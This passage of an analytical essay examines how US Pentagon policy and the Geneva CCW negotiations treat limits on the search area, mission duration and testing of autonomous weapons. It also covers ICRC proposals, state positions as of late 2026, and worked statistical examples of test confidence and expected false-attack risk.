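It is hard to judge how well the policy works. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed a review, or the reviews were secret. Either way, the public had no example of how reviewers judge a search area.

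### Work's case against constant supervision

Work thought the 2012 edition too vague about how a human decision to use a weapon relates to what the weapon does next. In 2021 he proposed seven principles to fill the gap, and three of them concern limits on area and time:

- Whoever authorises an attack must know enough about the weapon's expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether non-combatants are in the engagement area (principle 4).
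- Once a person has started the attack, the weapon may finish it alone, within authorised limits that include "spatial, and temporal bounds" (principle 5).
- Supervision after launch is optional, and whether a mission needs it depends partly on the area and time involved (principle 6).

Work therefore proposed a limit on area nearly two years before the directive contained one, though he gave no numbers either.

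Work points out that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the decision to launch can meet this standard. He was arguing against people who believe that a human must approve or watch every step of an attack, which the directive does not require. His example is the CBU-105, whose 40 warheads would need 40 operators to supervise them in the seconds before they attack. Work fears that requiring such supervision would push commanders towards unguided bombs, which nobody supervises in flight and which could kill more bystanders.

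The example suits Work's argument well because the warheads search such a small area for such a short time that a last look could prevent few mistakes. When a munition searches for half an hour, however, the situation has time to change and an operator has time to look. Work accepts that designers can include points at which a person decides whether the weapon should continue, but only "when feasible and valuable". A compromise would be to require contact with the operator after the weapon has searched for a set time or over a set area, rather than at every step. The directive already requires a weapon that reaches its limits to stop or get operator input, but it lets the commander set those limits.

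Without supervision after launch, nobody can correct the weapon's mistakes, so confidence in it has to come from tests carried out beforehand.

### What testing can prove

The 2023 directive requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected and stay within its limits. The 2012 edition used the stronger word "ensure". The newer wording is more realistic because a finite number of tests can show only that the risk of a false attack is probably below some level, not that it is zero.

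Suppose testers want to show that the chance of a false attack is under 5 per cent per mission. If the true chance were exactly 5 per cent, the weapon would have a 0.95 chance of completing one mission without a false attack, and a chance of 0.95ⁿ of completing *n* independent missions without one. The testers need enough missions to make such a clean record unlikely for a weapon that bad. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that means

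**0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4**

or 59 missions. The table gives the results for three levels of risk. These are standard statistical calculations, not Pentagon requirements.

| Risk per mission to rule out | Missions needed with no false attacks | Missions needed if there is one | Chance of at least one false attack in 100 missions at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 99% |
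| 1% | 299 | 473 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10% |

The last column shows why the 59-mission test would not reassure a commander who planned to launch a hundred of these weapons. A risk just under 5 per cent per mission would pass the test and still make at least one false attack almost certain over the hundred launches. The three free flights of LOCAAS were far fewer than even the easiest test requires.

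Short tests can also reject good weapons. A weapon with a true risk of 1 per cent, a fifth of the permitted level, has a 45 per cent chance of making at least one false attack in 59 missions. Testers should decide in advance how many false attacks they will allow. If they extend the test whenever the result is bad, a poor weapon gets extra chances to pass. They also have to count correct attacks, because a weapon that never attacked anything would make no false attacks.

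All these figures assume that the missions are independent and represent the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon, and both are hard to arrange. If testers fly about six missions at each of ten sites, and the objects at a site largely determine whether the weapon errs, the 59 missions are closer to ten independent tests. Ten tests without an error rule out only a risk above about 26 per cent. Flying the seeker on an aircraft without releasing the weapon makes it cheaper to visit more sites, but those sites still have to resemble the places where soldiers will use the weapon.

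The test missions must also match the real ones in area and duration. If testers show that the risk is under 5 per cent in a search of 10 square kilometres, they have shown only that it is under about 23 per cent in a search of 50 square kilometres, even if the density of false targets is the same and errors are independent. A longer patrol would add the risks that new traffic arrives and that information goes out of date.

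A software update weakens the evidence further, because the tests measured the old version. The directive requires new testing after changes, to check that critical safety features still work. It also requires proof that developers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour, so updates are expected. If developers updated the software every month and the 299 missions had to be repeated each time, testers would have to run about ten missions a day. Testers can save time by running the new software on recordings from earlier flights, if developers have not used those recordings to improve it. But recordings cannot show what the sensor would have seen if the new software had steered the weapon somewhere else.

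Enemies can change the conditions after testing ends. A weapon might pass 299 missions against every known decoy and then fail repeatedly against one that an enemy built after examining a captured weapon. The directive calls for tests against adversaries who adapt, and teams that try to fool the weapon can find many weaknesses. But their attempts are not a random sample of what a future enemy will try, so the 95 per cent figure does not cover the risk from new countermeasures.

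Monitoring in service is therefore needed to catch what the tests missed. In the watchdog survey reported by KJZZ, three of the ten officials did not know whether their AI projects would be monitored continuously after deployment. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Not all the projects were weapons and some were at an early stage, so these figures are not a count of breaches of the directive. The office that helps teams apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

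### Where the policy stands in December 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump set a deadline of 90 days, or about 3 September, for updating the directive. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by The Washington Post, states that no new edition had appeared by the end of September. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of the same reporting, also describes the revision as unfinished.

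No replacement for the 2023 edition is publicly known as of early December, so it remains the latest public text. It isn't known what a new edition would require on search area, mission duration or review. The Pentagon could have finished a revision without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

Outsiders have had to guess at the content. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by former officials Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assesses the memorandum. Horowitz, a former director of the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, thinks an update makes sense given the pace of technology, but wrote in June that everything depended on its unknown substance. Nguyen wants Congress to put the revised rules into law, which would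 make it harder for one administration to loosen them quietly but would also make mistakes in them slower to correct. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in Congress, though the panel's approval alone does not make the rules law.

The April doctrine covers how American forces choose targets. It is not public, but Bloomberg reporters saw it, and NDTV published their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

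Moving humans from initiating actions to monitoring them would replace human approval with a veto, which is a weaker check on unintended engagements. The doctrine also predicts that AI will speed up operations, which would leave operators less time to use the veto. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This does not necessarily conflict with the doctrine, because the doctrine's passage is about the future.

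The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may affect how quickly such weapons enter service. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in September, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it aims to begin operations in October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the office preparing the command will try a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with authority over operational testing. That authority could bring tests closer to the conditions soldiers face, but it would also give an organisation created to spread these weapons a say in whether they are ready. Neither report mentions a change to the directive's senior review.

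### Faster approval or stricter review

Hegseth has made the case for speed most fully in a memo on counter-drone weapons, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, because troops without a defence may die while officials review paperwork. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim or time-limited approvals. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and each service must use other services' test results instead of repeating the tests. Hegseth signed the memo on 28 September and reissued it in November as a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). It covers only counter-drone systems and does not change the rules for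 using them.

The case for quick approval is strong for a base under attack, where delay can leave people undefended. Sharing test results also avoids wasted work, but results from one base may not apply to another that faces the same enemy drone and has very different friendly air traffic. The case is usually weaker for a weapon sent out to search for targets, because delay may mean missing a military opportunity rather than leaving anyone undefended.

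Human Rights Watch argues for stricter rules. It accepts that the 2023 directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having a process, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It wants the Pentagon to be more open about which weapons it has reviewed, and clearer about who decides that a review is necessary. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) notes that the revised directive clarified the review process but still did not forbid any autonomous weapon.

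Without a known example of a senior review, people who want faster approval cannot show how much delay the process causes, and those who want strict review cannot show that it has stopped a dangerous weapon. Publishing the number of reviews, how long they took and how many weapons failed would help settle both questions without revealing how any weapon works.

Interim approval can be compatible with careful review if it comes with tight limits. Officials could approve a weapon for the search area and mission duration that its tests covered, then extend those limits as evidence from similar conditions accumulated. This would get some weapons to troops sooner, but commanders would have to stay within the limits even when they wanted to search a larger area than the tests had covered.

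## International proposals to limit area and duration

The Pentagon's directive binds only American forces, and it lets commanders choose how much ground a weapon searches and for how long. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments want international rules that would restrict both. Their argument starts from existing law, which already gives commanders duties they can fulfil only if they know roughly where and when an attack will occur.

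### What the law already requires

Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department adviser, explains these duties in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The duties appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to that treaty, but distinction and proportionality also bind it as customary law, which applies to states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

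Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank nearly always qualifies because it is military by nature, but a bridge or a phone mast qualifies only because of its location, purpose or use, and stops qualifying if the enemy no longer needs it. A commander who sends a weapon to attack a bridge some time in the next day assumes the enemy will still be using it when the weapon strikes.

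Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying a tank may bring much the same advantage on one road as on the next, but the number of people nearby can range from none to hundreds.

Commanders must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They launch a searching weapon before anyone has found the target, so instead of checking the object itself, they can find out who lives in the search area, what traffic uses it and how soon that information will be out of date.

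Trumbull points out that the law requires only that commanders make reasonable, good-faith judgements from the information they have or should have, and that circumstances can also change while an ordinary long-range missile is in flight. Such judgements become harder as the search area and mission duration grow. A commander who can reasonably judge the situation in one field for the next ten minutes may be unable to do so for a whole district over a day.

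### Searching 100 square miles for a day

Trumbull gives the example of a weapon that loiters for 24 hours over a grid of 100 square miles (about 259 square kilometres), looking for enemy tanks. The grid is about five times the area planned for LOCAAS. If the weapon finds a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, civilians are unlikely to be near. If the tank is driving through a town, the danger to civilians could be much greater, and an operator who is not watching may not know about it. A strike in the town would be unlawful if the expected civilian deaths were excessive compared with the military value of destroying one tank, though Trumbull does not call it unlawful.

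In an invented example, a strike in the fields would kill no civilians, a strike in town would kill ten, and the town covers a tenth of the search area. If the tank is equally likely to be anywhere, the expected toll is one death. A commander might accept one death for a tank but not ten, and so might approve a search based on the average even though a strike in town would be unacceptable. Excluding the town would remove all the expected deaths and shrink the search area by only a tenth.

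A boundary that keeps a weapon out of a town does less to protect people who leave the town. During a 24-hour mission, families may move out and camp in the fields. A time limit or an updated map would protect them better.

In another of Trumbull's examples, a loitering weapon recognises armoured vehicles 99 per cent of the time but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it passes seven buses and its errors are independent, it is slightly more likely than not to attack at least one. Trumbull suggests using it at night, when buses are empty, and programming it not to fly within 500 feet of a school. If the grid held 20 schools, the excluded areas around them would cover less than 1 per cent of it.

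A limit on where a weapon may fly would also have to restrict where it may strike. LOCAAS would have scanned a strip about 650 metres wide, so a weapon with that sensor could stay 500 feet (about 150 metres) from a school and still detect a bus in the car park. A correct attack on a tank parked beside houses could also kill more people at night, when more of them are at home.

### What the Red Cross proposes

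The ICRC wants legal limits on the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack and on the "duration, geographic scope and scale of use". Trumbull links the proposal to the uncertainty in his tank example. If nobody knows when or where the weapon will strike, it is hard to judge whether an object will still be a military objective and how many civilians will be near it. Limiting the scale of use would also reduce the damage a weapon can do if its first attack is a mistake.

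In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) called for two further rules in any treaty. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and the other would confine the rest to objects that are military by nature. The second rule would make duration less important for distinction, since a tank will probably still be a lawful target a day later, while a bridge may not be. It would also have ruled out as targets the petrol stations that, according to Ukrainian specialists, Russian drone software could recognise. It would not solve the proportionality problem, because striking a tank beside a block of flats could still cause excessive harm to civilians.

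Bode and Watts support rules of this kind and argue that weapons designed to find people conflict with the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. A camera may detect a human figure, but whether that person is a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender often depends on information the camera cannot capture.

### The Geneva draft

Governments discuss limits on area and duration mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose Amended Protocol II covers mines. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 an expert group agreed that states should limit the types of target, the duration and the scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). Over the next three years the group, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands,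 developed a fuller draft.

The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), deals with area and duration in several places:

- It prohibits using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.
- States should restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
- They should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.
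- They should make sure that somebody can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

The draft gives no figures for its limits on area and time, and it says only that states "should" adopt them, which is weaker than a prohibition. A search so wide or so long that nobody could foresee its effects would still be prohibited under the first point. The cap on engagements matters most for a weapon with several warheads or a group of weapons that share a fault.

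The text changed again before the experts adopted it. The UN's disarmament office lists a June version and two later drafts before the final report (UNODA, 2026). On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" could weaken existing duties, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

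The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also thought the text was "substantially diluted", Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

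The chair's summary of the adopted report mentions human judgement, control and measures to reduce risk, but not area or duration. But on the last day, Türkiye referred to a paragraph that it read as allowing autonomous functions within "mission parameters" a person had authorised. The adopted report therefore probably still includes some idea of limits set in advance, though its wording may differ from the December list.

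The chair also clarified which weapons the text covers. In the United Nations transcript of that final day, he distinguished between a particular formation identified by the attack's planners and a class of targets from which the weapon itself chooses. Only weapons that choose within a class count as autonomous, and American policy draws a similar line. On this reading, the text would cover LOCAAS but probably not the CBU-105. It also covers any weapon capable of such a choice, whatever its designers intended, so a maker could not avoid the rules by advertising a drone as operator-controlled while leaving an autonomous mode in its software.

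### The outcome in November 2026

The member states then held a five-day review conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A binding protocol is one possibility. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

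Much of the argument was over whether the mandate should say "negotiate". Some delegations refused to accept the word, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It urged governments to act on a resolution that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The conference therefore created no new binding limit on area or duration, and the new process may run until 2028 without producing one.

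### Where states disagree

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 states supported such rules, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Austria fears that without binding rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

Other states have put more weight on limits that depend on the circumstances and a text everybody can accept. In September, Australia, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea said they could accept or broadly support the chair's draft. France stressed that it was not a treaty and that states could refine it later. Switzerland wanted something more ambitious but saw a possible compromise in a text that banned some weapons and regulated others. This group overlaps with the first, because a government can want a treaty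 with flexible limits.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States objects partly to the wording. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, US diplomats argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a central phrase in the draft, was a new term that existing law did not require. They preferred to spell out the existing rules and specific measures for following them. Türkiye joined the consensus in September but insisted that the text created no new obligations and should not lead to a treaty.

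The US directive on autonomous weapons already limits time and area, so the United States objects less to such limits than to having an international agreement define them.

### Objections to fixed limits

The most obvious objection to a numerical limit on search area is that the same area can hold very different numbers of people. One square kilometre of a city might hold 5,000 people. At the invented shipping density used earlier for TASM, 1,000 square kilometres of open sea would hold about 0.3 neutral ships, or six people if each ship had a crew of 20. A single worldwide cap would therefore be too strict at sea or too loose in cities. The December draft does not contain such a cap, however, and a treaty could set different rules for populated areas and the open ocean.

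Any numerical limit would also be somewhat arbitrary, since nothing changes suddenly between 50 and 51 square kilometres. A cap of 50 square kilometres could make a weapon useless against ships and still let it search an entire town. The 30-day self-destruct limit for mines in Amended Protocol II is similarly arbitrary, but it gave engineers a standard they could test. Armies gave up little by accepting it, however, because the longest usual setting on American self-destructing mines is 15 days.

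A cap on each weapon's search area is also easy to get around, because ten munitions limited to 50 square kilometres each can search 500 square kilometres together. Any numerical limit would have to cover the whole operation, which is probably why the December draft refers to the operation's scale.

If a proposal sets no numerical limits, a very large search can comply as easily as a small one, as under the Pentagon's directive. Governments could reduce this problem by publishing their own limits for different settings, even if they never agreed on a shared figure.

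Limits on search area and duration would be hard to verify. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry, Tom Watts wrote that outsiders generally cannot tell whether a system is an autonomous weapon because they cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. Outsiders would also struggle to check a search boundary or timer, because it is a software setting that soldiers could change in minutes.

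Limits on area and time leave somewhat better evidence than an operator's approval. Investigators who know when and where a drone was launched can compare this with the time and place of impact, and the drone's memory, if recovered, may contain the settings. These checks are possible only after an attack, and an army can encrypt the memory. Watts recommends that governments publish more about what their operators do, and cites an American presentation in Geneva on a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. The December draft also calls for internal investigations of incidents. None of these measures amounts to inspection, but the lack of inspection does not favour relying on existing law alone, since outsiders cannot inspect a commander's judgement about proportionality either.

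The last objection is that strict limits could push commanders towards cruder weapons. Work made this argument about unguided bombs, and Russia says autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians in war. They may be right where the alternative is shelling the same district. The argument fails where the alternative is not attacking at all, as when nobody knows where a missile launcher is and no other weapon can look for it. Unlike a ban, a limit on area still lets commanders use the weapon where somebody has located the target well enough for a small search. The relevant comparison is between the expected harm from that limited search and from whatever the commander would do instead.

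### Limiting expected risk instead

States could meet several of these objections by limiting the expected number of wrong attacks rather than square kilometres or hours. In the Air Force models, this number is *qaA*, the product of the error rate, the density of false targets and the area searched. If the highest acceptable value is *R*, the largest permitted area is

***A* = *R* / (*qa*)**

The table uses the error rate from the Air Force example, about 0.0254, and a limit of 0.05 expected false attacks per mission, or roughly a 5 per cent chance of one. The middle density comes from spreading that example's 25 false targets over 50 square kilometres, and the other densities are invented. The last column shows the risk if every place had the same 50-square-kilometre box and no real target were present.

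| Place | False targets per square km | Largest area under the risk limit | Chance of a false attack in 50 square km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.01 | 197 square km | 1% |
| Countryside | 0.5 | 3.9 square km | 47% |
| Town | 20 | 0.1 square km | nearly 100% |

The same limit also restricts mission duration. At this error rate, the weapon is allowed to encounter about two false targets per mission. If it monitors an initially empty road where ten such vehicles arrive every hour, it reaches the limit in about 12 minutes. Better software would allow longer monitoring or a wider search, which addresses the objection that fixed limits ignore improvements in technology.

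A risk limit is only as reliable as the estimates used to set it. If the desert in the table held ten times as many false targets as the planners thought, a search of 197 square kilometres would have a 39 per cent chance of a false attack. Commanders who want a larger search area also have an incentive to choose optimistic estimates, and error rates are usually secret.

A single value of *R* also cannot replace the duty of proportionality. The formula counts a strike on a decoy the same as a strike on a bus, and it leaves out bystanders killed when the weapon hits the right tank. Planners would have to estimate those deaths separately and weigh them against the value of the target.

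Limits on expected risk and fixed limits on area and duration work better together. Planners could use expected risk to decide how much searching a mission justifies, then set a boundary and a timer to match before launch. The weapon can stay within both without estimating how many buses are in a district, and after a mistaken attack investigators could check the settings and the estimates behind them.
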